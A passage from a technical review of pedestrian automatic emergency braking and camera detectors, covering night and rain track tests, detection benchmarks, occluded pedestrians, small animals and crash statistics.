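
| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, dipped headlamps, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
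| Black, main beam, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, dipped headlamps | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, dipped headlamps | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

Street lighting helped only with some combinations of car and clothing. The Mazda lost 31% of its speed under 10 lux and 84% under 20 lux when the dummy wore black. When the dummy wore white, extra lighting made little difference to the Mazda but helped the Honda.

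The Mazda responded to a dummy in plain black but not to the same dummy with reflective strips. A shortage of light cannot explain this, because the strips send more headlamp light back to the camera. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright pieces rather than a whole person. They left open whether roadworkers' clothes, which are fluorescent between the strips, would avoid the problem. AAA's results nine months later suggest that such clothes avoid it for some cars but not for the Accord.

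A pedestrian in reflective clothing stands out clearly from the background, but a network also has to recognise the outline as a person. If its training images included few people dressed this way, brighter headlamps would not help much, though training it on more such images might.

### Dipped headlamps and main beam

IIHS has tested far more cars in its rating programme. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) describes the night test, which is run on dry pavement with less than 1 lux of surrounding light. An adult dummy crosses the road in front of a car doing 19 or 40 km/h, or moves along the edge of the lane as a car approaches from behind at 40 or 60 km/h. Each car makes five runs at each speed, with dipped headlamps and with main beam.

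Of the first 23 vehicles, 19 had earned one of the top two ratings in daylight, but only 11 did so at night. Four performed too poorly at night to receive any credit. One vehicle, the Nissan Pathfinder, avoided the dummy in both scenarios, at every speed and with either headlamp setting. Most of the vehicles in the second-highest group avoided the dummy on main beam in all but the 60 km/h test, but performed poorly with dipped headlamps.

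A later analysis put a figure on the difference. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, used 5,894 IIHS trials with 212 vehicles. They calculated a "brake threat number", which compares the braking a car needs to avoid the dummy with the braking it has available. For a stationary dummy, this is roughly

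brake threat number = v² / (2da)

where v is the car's speed, d is its distance from the dummy when it starts to brake and a is its maximum deceleration. Below 1, the car can stop in time.

On average, the number stayed below 1 up to 67 km/h by day and with main beam at night, but only up to 49 km/h with dipped headlamps. With maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared, a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 67 km/h and 9 metres from 49 km/h. The similar results by day and with main beam fit the optical prediction that a lack of light limits cameras at night, but drivers have to dip their headlamps for oncoming traffic.

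The true limits are probably lower than these averages suggest. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues began with 6,919 tests and removed invalid trials, outliers and tests in which the car did not brake automatically. Their figures therefore describe how well cars brake once they respond, and exclude cases like the Accord's, in which the car never reacted.

### What the night results say about radar

All three cars in the clothing study had forward cameras, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey don't say which two, but they were almost certainly the Honda and the Mazda, because Subaru's EyeSight at the time used only cameras to look ahead. The camera-only Subaru therefore did far better than the two cars with radar.

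The Tesla Model 3 that failed every night run in 2019 had radar as well as cameras. The 2025 car, which had only cameras, avoided the dummy in four runs out of five. Tesla had also changed the cameras and software, so removing the radar may not have contributed to the improvement. But the older car's radar did not prevent it from hitting the dummy when the rest of the system failed to respond.

One likely reason is the way the software combines the sensors. For example, if the camera detects a pedestrian in 60% of cases and the radar in 90%, and their misses are unrelated, software that brakes when either sensor detects someone will respond in 96% of cases. Software that brakes only when both do will respond in 54%, which is worse than the camera alone. Designers may still prefer the second rule because it removes many false alarms. Honda's braking system relies on the camera to identify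 the type of object, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian whom the camera doesn't recognise, even if the radar echo is clear.

The results show that a car travelling at 40 km/h does not need radar to detect an adult on a dark, dry road. They can't show that radar adds nothing, because the cars also differed in cameras, headlamps, software and braking rules. The Forester's two cameras also measure distance directly, an advantage that other camera-only cars may lack. A fairer comparison would test the same car with its radar on and off, with software tuned for each setup.

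Earlier IIHS ratings do not clearly favor either approach. In 2022, the Subaru Outback and Ascent earned the second-highest night rating, below the Toyota Camry and Highlander. Three Volkswagen models whose emergency braking used only radar earned the third-highest. IIHS based the Volkswagens' night ratings on their daytime results, so darkness did not cause their lower ratings.

### Water on the windscreen

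AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested emergency braking with simulated rain, isolating the effect of water on the windscreen from that of rain in the air. A nozzle sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran. On a windscreen of 1.2 square metres, that equals 50 mm/h of rain landing on the glass. The road was dry, the air was clear, and the nozzle was not aimed at the radar sensors.

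The cars drove in daylight towards a soft, stationary dummy car at 40 and 56 km/h (25 and 35 mph). AAA left out a fourth vehicle, a Volkswagen Tiguan, after finding that its emergency braking used only radar. The table shows the number of collisions.

| Car | 40 km/h, dry | 40 km/h, spray | 56 km/h, dry | 56 km/h, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
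| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AAA reports that 17% of the spray runs at the lower speed and 33% at the higher speed ended in a collision. The 17% appears to include two RAV4 runs that the testers cancelled to protect the car, and without them the figure is 20%, or two of ten runs. The whole increase over the runs without spray came from the RAV4, since the Santa Fe never hit the target and the Enclave did slightly better with the spray.

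Water did not noticeably shorten the distance at which the RAV4 first gave a warning. At 40 km/h, this distance averaged about 23 metres without spray and 24 metres with it. In one spray run, however, the car did not brake until it was 7 metres from the target, compared with about 18 metres when dry. In the worst run at 56 km/h, it began braking at its usual distance but still hit the target at 36 km/h. The car may have stopped detecting the target after the first detection, which can happen with a camera when water runs across the glass between wiper strokes. If so, a test that records only the first detection would not reveal the problem.

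AAA also stamped a mixture of dirt and insect remains onto the glass in front of the cameras, and none of those runs ended in a collision. The water did more harm to lane keeping, which needs a camera to follow the painted lines. The cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs with spray.

We can infer little from these results about detecting pedestrians in rain at night, because a car is a much larger target and daylight gives the camera plenty of light. AAA's 2025 night tests and the IIHS night ratings use dry roads. The sprinkler tests in Virginia combined rain, darkness and a pedestrian dummy, but the cars did not have to brake.

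### A child behind parked cars

The IIHS daytime rating includes a test in which a child dummy darts into the road from behind two parked cars and the approaching car has to brake. IIHS left this test out of the night rating because few child pedestrian deaths occur at night. That is a reasonable use of limited track time, but it means the night rating doesn't measure how cars respond to anyone, including adults, who steps out from behind a vehicle in the dark.

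The American rule on emergency braking, FMVSS 127, also has a test with a partly hidden crossing route. NHTSA corrected an error in that scenario in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). European test laboratories use Euro NCAP's current protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), which has an appendix on the dimensions of the obstructions.

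These dimensions matter because the layout determines whether any car could pass the test. The formula for driving past a parked van gives the highest speed from which a car can always stop, calculated here with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Dummy's speed | Distance from cover to the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 1 m | 21 km/h |
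| 5 km/h | 1.5 m | 39 km/h |
| 8 km/h | 1.5 m | 19 km/h |

A car that passes at 35 km/h could fail at the same speed if the parked cars were moved half a metre. Results from different programmes are therefore comparable only if the obstructions and the dummy's speed match.

Tests of emergency braking also leave out the best defence against hitting a hidden child, which is to slow down before anyone appears. The test driver holds a steady speed until the car reacts, so the result depends on how quickly the system detects the dummy and brakes. This is appropriate for emergency braking, because the human chooses the speed. A driverless car chooses its own speed, so the same test would not show whether it slows down where someone could be hidden.

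### Waymo's simulated emergencies

Waymo tests its driverless cars against sudden hazards in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes scenarios in which another road user causes a conflict and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo chooses these scenarios using data on human driving, its own test data and expert knowledge of where the cars operate. It builds the simulations from sensor data recorded on a track or public roads, or from artificial sensor data.

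The company then compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. Both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury count towards the result. The 2022 version of the paper explains that the model's response time follows a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the conflict takes to develop. A child who runs out from behind a van creates a conflict almost at once, so the model driver responds quickly. A car that drifts slowly out of its lane has a longer ramp-up time, so the model driver responds later. Lowering the intercept makes the model driver respond faster in every scenario, which makes the test harder to pass.

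The choice of intercept can matter a lot for hidden pedestrians. In the parked-van example, a model driver who responds 0.2 seconds sooner could avoid a collision while travelling about 10 km/h faster. Waymo sets the intercept itself for each group of scenarios, so the standard is less independent than an IIHS rating.

An attentive human is a more demanding benchmark than average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. Simulation also allows far more hidden-pedestrian scenarios than any track could, but the result depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces sensors and people. Waymo says it has calibrated the simulator with data from years of development, but one of the models that Luo and colleagues tested did far better in simulation than on the track. Waymo's method also tests cameras, radar and lidar together, so it can't show how a camera-only car would perform.

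### From track tests to ratings and law

The law does not require Euro NCAP's star ratings, but carmakers want them for advertising. In 2026 Euro NCAP added "robustness layers", which vary the standard tests to find systems that work only in ideal conditions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes the aim as rewarding systems that perform consistently in realistic conditions. The carmaker predicts how its car will perform, and a laboratory checks the predictions.

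Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) groups the variations for frontal collisions under speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare. In one, an adult crosses at 8 km/h, faster than the 5 km/h in AAA's test. The variations also include darkness, which affected the camera most in the IDIADA sensor study. There is no heading for rain, so the track checks give buyers little assurance about emergency braking in heavy rain.

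In the United States, IIHS began requiring one of the top two night ratings for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, in 2023. The government's star ratings have been slower to change. NHTSA decided in December 2024 to add pedestrian emergency braking from the 2026 model year, then postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

FMVSS 127 would go further because carmakers could not sell new cars that fail it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) lists its main requirements. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians by day and in darkness. They must also brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). With dipped headlamps, the average car in the IIHS trials could avoid the dummy only at speeds up to 49 km/h, although braking at 72 km/h may not prevent a collision. NHTSA estimated that the rule would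 save at least 360 lives a year.

The rule dates from May 2024, and most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. An industry group challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, but the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

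The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the move "an unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The track results give each side some support. Two of AAA's four cars hit the dummy in most of their night runs at only 40 km/h, so many systems still need work. But the Camry avoided it every time, and the Pathfinder had already passed every IIHS night test in 2022, including one at 60 km/h. The technology therefore exists, at least at those speeds, and other models still need to match it without causing too many false alarms. NHTSA has asked for data on needless braking as part of the consultation.

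Until the rule takes effect, American carmakers have only a much weaker voluntary commitment. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Those tests use a vehicle as the target, so a car could qualify even if it can't detect pedestrians.

### No requirement to brake for small animals

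None of these programmes requires a car to detect a cat, a dog or a fox, so a carmaker could do well in all three with software that never brakes for a cat. The targets in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) include an adult, a child, a bicyclist and a motorcyclist. IIHS uses adult and child dummies, and its separate vehicle test uses a car, a motorcycle and a lorry trailer. FMVSS 127 covers vehicles and pedestrians.

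In 2025, Chinese television and the car website Dongchedi staged driver-assistance tests that included an animal on the road at night and a child coming out from behind cover. The test methods are disputed, so the results are not reliable enough to rank cars.

A standard for small animals would also have to define a good response. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes fully for a cat could be hit from behind, while full braking on an empty residential street would carry little risk. A test could score detection separately by recording the distance at which the car first detects the animal, then check whether the car slows down when the road behind is clear.

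## Image datasets that score detectors on night, rain, animals and hidden people

Image datasets contain thousands of real people photographed from cars in ordinary traffic, some of them in the dark or half hidden behind parked vehicles, whereas a track test uses one or two dummies. Annotators draw a box around each person and vehicle, and researchers compare a detector's boxes with theirs. This comparison tests only the detector, not the car's braking.

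### How the scoring works

A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps the annotator's box enough. Most benchmarks require an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5.

Overlap scores penalise small position errors somewhat too heavily when the object is small. In the example camera from the optics calculations, an adult 30 metres away fills a box 34 pixels wide and 117 high. If the detector draws a box of the right size but 5 pixels too far right and 5 too low, the IoU is 0.69 and the detection counts. The same error on a cat at 30 metres, in a box of 31 by 17 pixels, gives an IoU of 0.42, so the benchmark records a miss and a false alarm. But 5 pixels at that distance is only 7 centimetres, which makes no difference to braking.

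Suppose some test images contain five pedestrians and the detector returns six boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence. At each row, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the five pedestrians found so far.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
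| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.67 | 0.8 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, only the top four boxes count, so precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and the miss rate is 40%. Average precision (AP) takes in every threshold at once. The simplest version adds up the precision at each correct detection and divides by the number of pedestrians:

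AP = (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.71

The pedestrian the detector never found adds nothing. Benchmarks usually smooth the precision figures first, which gives 0.72 here. If there are several classes of object, they average the AP across classes.

Pedestrian benchmarks often use a different summary, the log-average miss rate. For EuroCity Persons, a dataset with more than 200,000 labelled people in 31 European cities, this is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine confidence thresholds, which allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. Even at the strictest threshold, a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce a false alarm about every three seconds. Tracking would remove many of these, and others would lie outside the car's path, but a production car may still need a higher threshold and so miss more people than the benchmark figure suggests.

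### Misses behind a good average

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 900 are close and in plain view and 100 are distant or half hidden. A detector that finds 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones has an overall recall of 88.5%. If it raises few false alarms, its AP would be close to 0.9, even though it misses 70 of the 100 distant or half-hidden pedestrians.

Some benchmarks leave hard cases out of the main score. For CityPersons, a dataset of daytime street scenes, researchers usually report results on a "reasonable" subset of people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that this rule can exclude a pedestrian directly in front of the car, while a missed person in a distant crowd still counts against the detector.

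One paper proposes a separate score for clearly visible people within 22 metres. It calculates this distance for a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road: 12 metres of braking, 4 metres travelled while the computer processes the image, 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car, and a 2-metre margin. It also separates false alarms near real pedestrians from "ghost detections" with no pedestrian nearby, which would disrupt driving more.

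### Trained in sunshine, tested at night

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American dashcam dataset, and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a Swiss dataset. The table gives the results for YOLO11m, which had the highest AP in clear weather.

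| Condition | People missed | Precision for people | AP for people | AP for cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 45% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Fog | 55% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Snow | 53% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 58% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Night | 64% | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Even on a clear day, the detector missed nearly half of the labelled people. At night it missed more, but its precision hardly changed, so darkness mostly led to more misses, not more false alarms. *MobileOcc* (2025) reports the same pattern in a manual check of 300 frames from a mobile robot. In *YOLO-Night*, a small detector of the same family found large, nearby objects in mildly dark scenes but did noticeably worse with strong reflections or very dark backgrounds.

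Mahin and colleagues found that night lowered average precision (AP) by 50 to 63%, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. This average overstates the loss for the road users that matter most here, because the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, but each class has the same weight as the 2,000 cars. For YOLO11m, AP fell by 54% across all four classes and by 27% across only cars and people.

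The comparison also mixes weather with a change of country and camera. Fog and snow barely reduced car detection, so the change of dataset alone probably did it little harm, though it may have hurt detection of people more. Mahin and colleagues intentionally tested detectors that had been trained without night images, so some of the loss at night comes from that gap in training. The results therefore show how detectors perform outside their training conditions and don't establish the limit of what a camera can detect in the dark.

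### Rain and the size of the object

Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) got a very different result when they compared wet and dry images from the same dataset. In *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, they ran several detectors on 2,903 rainy and 27,365 dry daytime images from BDD100K. The team comes from the universities of Galway and Limerick and the camera supplier Valeo. The detectors had been trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, with no further training on driving scenes.

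Rain made almost no difference overall. Faster R-CNN's AP slipped from 0.39 to 0.38, and YOLOv8m's rose from 0.311 to 0.313. The effect depended on how large the objects were in the image:

- Small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) lost only 0.003 of AP.
- Medium objects generally did better in rain. YOLOv8x's AP for them rose from 0.264 to 0.272.
- Large objects (over 96 by 96 pixels) did worse. RTMDet had the biggest loss, from 0.512 to 0.448.

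In the example camera, an adult counts as large within about 20 metres and as medium-sized from there to about 60.

The three size results use a stricter form of AP, which averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95 and so penalises badly placed boxes. Most of the detectors placed boxes slightly less accurately in rain but mislabelled objects less often. Brophy and colleagues speculate that medium-sized objects stand out more in rain because the background loses detail, while large objects are more exposed to obstruction because they cover more of the image. The first part fits their measurements, which show less detail in the background but no significant loss in the objects.

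Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost 21 to 27% of their AP for people in rain, while these detectors lost almost none. The labels are one likely reason. BDD100K's "rainy" label covers drizzle, downpours, drops on the windscreen and even scenes where the rain seems to have stopped. If most of the images show light rain, the few that show heavy rain barely affect the average. Mahin and colleagues also compared American dry scenes with Swiss wet ones, so part of their loss may not be due to rain. The true effect of ordinary daytime rain is probably small, which agrees with the optical calculations. Neither study gives a rainfall rate or tests rain at night.

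### Synthetic weather and darkness

Researchers can avoid vague labels by adding the weather themselves. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) use software to add rain, fog, snow or darkness to a normal photograph in steps of 2.5%, from none to the maximum. At each step they check whether the detector still gives the same label in roughly the same place. The "first failure" is the lowest severity at which it doesn't, and the detector's score is the average first-failure severity over 100 photographs.

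| Detector | Fog | Rain | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| YOLOv11s | 61% | 40% | 91% |

Faster R-CNN kept working until fog reached 70% and darkness reached 99%. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can work effectively at night and fail only in extreme darkness. Real night images contradict this because they have more noise relative to the signal than daylight photographs darkened in software. In the optics example, a coat and a hedge in daylight differ by 14 times the noise. Darkening that photograph a hundredfold in software shrinks the difference and the noise together, so the ratio stays near 14 until rounding destroys the detail. If the scene itself is a hundred times darker, the ratio falls to about 1. A fair simulation of night has to add the noise of a weak signal, and preferably headlamps and reflections.

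All the detectors' confidence dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60% rain severity, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software that draws the rain. Nobody has matched the software's percentages to millimetres of rain per hour, so an operator can't use them to decide when to stop driving.

Pettersen and Zhu also treat the average first failure as a safety limit, but many photographs fail well before the average. For the detector Detectron2 in fog, the standard deviation was 25 percentage points. If the failures followed a bell curve, about one photograph in six would fail more than 25 points below the average. The test tracks only the best-recognised object in each photograph, so the detector could lose a distant pedestrian without any change in the score. The step-by-step search is a good idea, and it could help define an operational design domain if it used calibrated rain and a pedestrian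 as the target.

### Moving to new streets

A detector's score on one dataset can be a poor guide to its score on another. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained the detector YOLOv8x on KITTI, a German driving dataset. Its average precision (AP) was 0.88 on KITTI but 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos. The same network trained on CityPersons scored 0.72 on CityPersons and 0.74 in Lagos. Someone who chose between the two by their scores on KITTI and CityPersons would have picked the worse one for Lagos. The two training sets differ in size, variety, camera and labelling, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

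Some designs also transfer better than others to new datasets. In *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Reda, El sheimy and Moussa tested COCO-trained detectors on KITTI. Under the stricter overlap rules, YOLO11-L's AP fell from 55.0% on COCO to 51.3% on KITTI, while RT-DETR-L's fell from 53.0% to 34.3%. After long retraining on KITTI images, both scored above 76% and RT-DETR-L was ahead. Differences between untuned detectors, as in the Virginia rain images, may therefore be a poor guide to how the same designs would compare in a production car.

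### People who are partly hidden

Datasets grade occlusion in different ways. In KITTI, annotators label each object as fully visible, partly occluded or largely occluded. In CityPersons, each person has one box around the whole body and another around the visible part, and visibility is the area of the second box divided by the area of the first. People who are less than 65% visible count as heavily occluded. In EuroCity Persons, the occluded group covers people who are 40 to 80% hidden.

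The table compares miss rates for mostly visible and heavily hidden people. The KITTI figures are miss rates at a single threshold and the others are log-average miss rates, so the figures are best compared within each row. The CityPersons figures come from Feifel and colleagues, and the EuroCity figures come from EuroCity Persons' *Detection benchmark*.

| Dataset and detector | Light | Mostly visible | Heavily hidden |
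|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8x | Day | 3% | 27% |
| CityPersons, F2DNet | Day | 9% | 33% |
| CityPersons, APD | Day | 9% | 47% |
| EuroCity, SPNet | Day | 4% | 22% |
| EuroCity, SPNet | Night | 7% | 23% |
| EuroCity, Faster R-CNN | Day | 10% | 38% |
| EuroCity, Faster R-CNN | Night | 20% | 70% |

Light occlusion affects detection much less. In KITTI, YOLOv8x missed 10% of partly hidden people. In CityPersons, APD missed 6% of people who were at least 90% visible and 8% of those who were 65 to 90% visible.

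Only the KITTI result is from 2026. The EuroCity benchmark has closed, and its night entries date from 2019 to 2021. Today's best detectors may do better, though heavy occlusion is still a problem for newer ones. In *DensePed-Lite* (2026), the baseline detector responded weakly or not at all to some partly visible people behind obstacles, while the new design responded with confidence.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that detectors trained on CityPersons missed significantly more people when any joint, from the ankles to the head, was hidden. A typical case is a person standing behind a car with only the upper body showing. The detectors also missed more people seen from the side than from the front or back, and a pedestrian stepping out to cross the road is usually side-on to the camera.

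Results from single images both overstate and understate how serious these misses are. A car gets another chance in the next frame, and if each frame independently missed a heavily hidden pedestrian 27% of the time, five frames in a row would all miss her only about once in 700 cases. But the misses tend to repeat, because a van that hides her legs in one frame also hides them in the next. No dataset of this kind scores a detector on a child who is completely out of view.

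If the detector finds a partly hidden person, the software may be able to recognise that something is blocking the view. Onyenweaku and colleagues compare two estimates of the person's distance. One uses the height of the box drawn around the person, which usually still spans the whole body. The other uses the nearest surface inside the box, which may belong to the obstacle. For one pedestrian in KITTI, the height gave 20.8 metres and the nearest surface gave 13.6. When one pedestrian is heavily hidden and another is fully visible, the comparison correctly identifies the hidden one 91% of the time. A planner could use this warning to slow the car. The method needs no extra sensor, but the team has not tested it at night or in rain. On video from their own robot, it worked no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

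### People whom the annotators could not see

Some of the EuroCity results look too good. The detector listed as Pedestrian2 has a lower miss rate by night than by day, both for occluded people (24% against 27%) and for people of all kinds (14% against 17%), though darkness is unlikely to make people easier to detect.

The streets may have been less crowded at night, but annotators may also have missed people, because they work from the same dark images as the detector. *MHF-Net* notes that the naked eye cannot easily find pedestrians in low-light colour images. Suppose annotators label 80 of the 100 people in front of the camera, and the detector finds 72 of those 80. The measured miss rate would be 10%, but the real rate would be 28% if the detector also missed the 20 unlabelled people. The people missing from the labels are the ones in dark clothes outside the headlamp beam, who are in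 the most danger.

A second sensor can reduce this problem. The KAIST dataset has about 95,000 pairs of colour and thermal images, so annotators can find a warm body that the colour image doesn't show. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) describes KAIST's original labels as noisy, but counting the people who appear only in the thermal images would still give a much better idea of how many pedestrians a camera-only car fails to detect at night.

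### Few animals in driving datasets

Most driving datasets provide no score for detecting small animals. KITTI and BDD100K have no animal class. Cityscapes, the source of the CityPersons images, groups animals with bins and pushchairs in a catch-all category that its benchmark ignores.

nuScenes is one of the better ones. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) describes dense city driving in two countries, with a broad list of classes that lets researchers study rare ones. Its annotators drew 787 boxes around animals, out of about 1.17 million boxes in total, or 0.07%. They labelled two frames per second, so if each animal stayed in view for five seconds, those boxes would represent only about 80 animals, with cats, dogs, deer and birds all in one class. The standard nuScenes detection benchmark then leaves that class out. Children are rare too, with one box for every hundred around adults.

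Researchers often discard the few animal results they might have had. *A Frequency Domain-Enhanced Transformer for Nighttime Object Detection* uses 28,653 night images from BDD100K and keeps only four classes: car, person, truck and rider. Brophy and colleagues' detectors could recognise cats and dogs, because COCO includes thousands of pictures of them, but the researchers discarded any label that BDD100K lacks when scoring, so the results would not show whether a detector had found a dog on a wet road.

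Datasets dedicated to animals mostly cover large ones. The dataset in *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* has 12,037 thermal images of deer at distances of 3 to 46 metres. About 70% of them show deer within 18 metres. Assuming a 1-second reaction time, a car on a dry road can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 39 km/h or less, so most of the images show deer that are too close for a car at country-road speeds to stop in time. Because the images are thermal, they also can't be used to train or test a detector for an ordinary colour camera.

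*Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more relevant collection of 11,479 colour images, in which annotators marked animals as well as people and vehicles. The collection includes 1,953 night images from an off-road test track and 823 images in rain. But unpaved tracks look very different from suburban streets, and the Lagos result suggests that a detector may not transfer well between them.

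### Obstacles without a name

A car can avoid a cat without recognizing it as one. Unknown-obstacle benchmarks test whether software can find objects on the road that don't belong to any class it was trained on. One detection method measures how poorly each patch of the image fits the known classes, and another looks for anything that rises above the road surface.

The second approach can detect quite small objects. In *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues put crates, tyres, toys and other objects on German roads and recorded them with a stereo camera. Their method could detect obstacles 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away, with few false alarms. A cat is about five times as tall, so a similar stereo system should have a fair chance of detecting one at that distance in daylight. The result doesn't apply to cars with a single forward view, or to a dark road where the two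 images have little texture to match.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a later benchmark, includes real animals among its unusual objects. One of its scores counts pixels, which gives more weight to large animals in the foreground. A cow filling 50,000 pixels would count as much as about 190 cats at 30 metres, each covering about 265 pixels. The benchmark also scores whole objects, which is a better measure for small animals.

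Occupancy networks divide the space around a vehicle into small blocks and estimate which are solid. They can also miss small objects. *MobileOcc* uses blocks 20 centimetres across and covers only the nearest 10 metres. A cat would fill two or three of these blocks, but with coarser blocks it could be merged with the road surface.

Detectors that accept free text can also work around a missing label, because a user can type "cat" or "fox". Two of the networks in the Virginia rain tests, GLIP and Grounding DINO, work this way, and they had the two highest scores of the five box detectors for the pedestrian dummy on the rainy night. That is encouraging, but the dummy represented a person, not an animal. A text prompt supplies the missing category but adds no detail to the image, so it should help most with an animal that is close and well lit. No driving benchmark appears to have tested free-text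 detectors on cats or foxes at night.

### Seeing, naming and braking

When a car runs over a cat, the software may have failed at any of three points. It may not have separated the cat from the road. It may have found an object but given it the wrong label or a confidence score below the threshold. Or it may have identified the cat and kept going because its rules don't allow hard braking for small animals.

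Labelled images can show whether a detector missed an object or gave it the wrong label, if the scoring counts these errors separately. The error-analysis tool that Brophy and colleagues used does this, but standard AP treats both as the same kind of error. A wrong label can be harmless, since a car that mistakes a large dog for a pedestrian will brake anyway, but the car may not brake if it mistakes a cat for a plastic bag.

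Nobody can work out a car's braking rule from an image dataset, and carmakers rarely publish scores for their production detectors on public benchmarks. Mahin and colleagues trained on 12,424 daytime images. Carmakers may train their networks on far more driving footage, much of it recorded at night, and those networks work on video from cameras tuned for the purpose. To find out why a particular car hit an animal, an investigator needs the car's own log of the objects it detected, the labels it gave them and when it began to brake.

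## Crash statistics from cars in use

Crash records show how well pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) works in ordinary traffic, where some cars have old wipers and people wear all kinds of clothes. The records don't include crashes AEB prevented, so researchers estimate those by comparing cars with and without it.

### The 2022 study

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared cars with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB). She used models on which it was optional, so the two groups were otherwise much the same. She counted pedestrian crashes per year of insurance cover. As a check, she also used quasi-induced exposure, a method that estimates how much each group of cars is on the road from crashes that pedestrian AEB should not affect.

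IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) covers nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. Cars with a pedestrian crash avoidance system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. The data for nearly 650 of the crashes also included the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

| Condition | Reduction in pedestrian crashes |
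|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
| Night, no street lights | none |
| Speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | none |
| Car turning | none |

The result for unlit roads matters most, because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night. It fits the optical calculations, but darkness may not be the only cause. Traffic on unlit roads is often fast, so a car has to detect a pedestrian from much further away. Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit there.

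### Larger studies, smaller benefits

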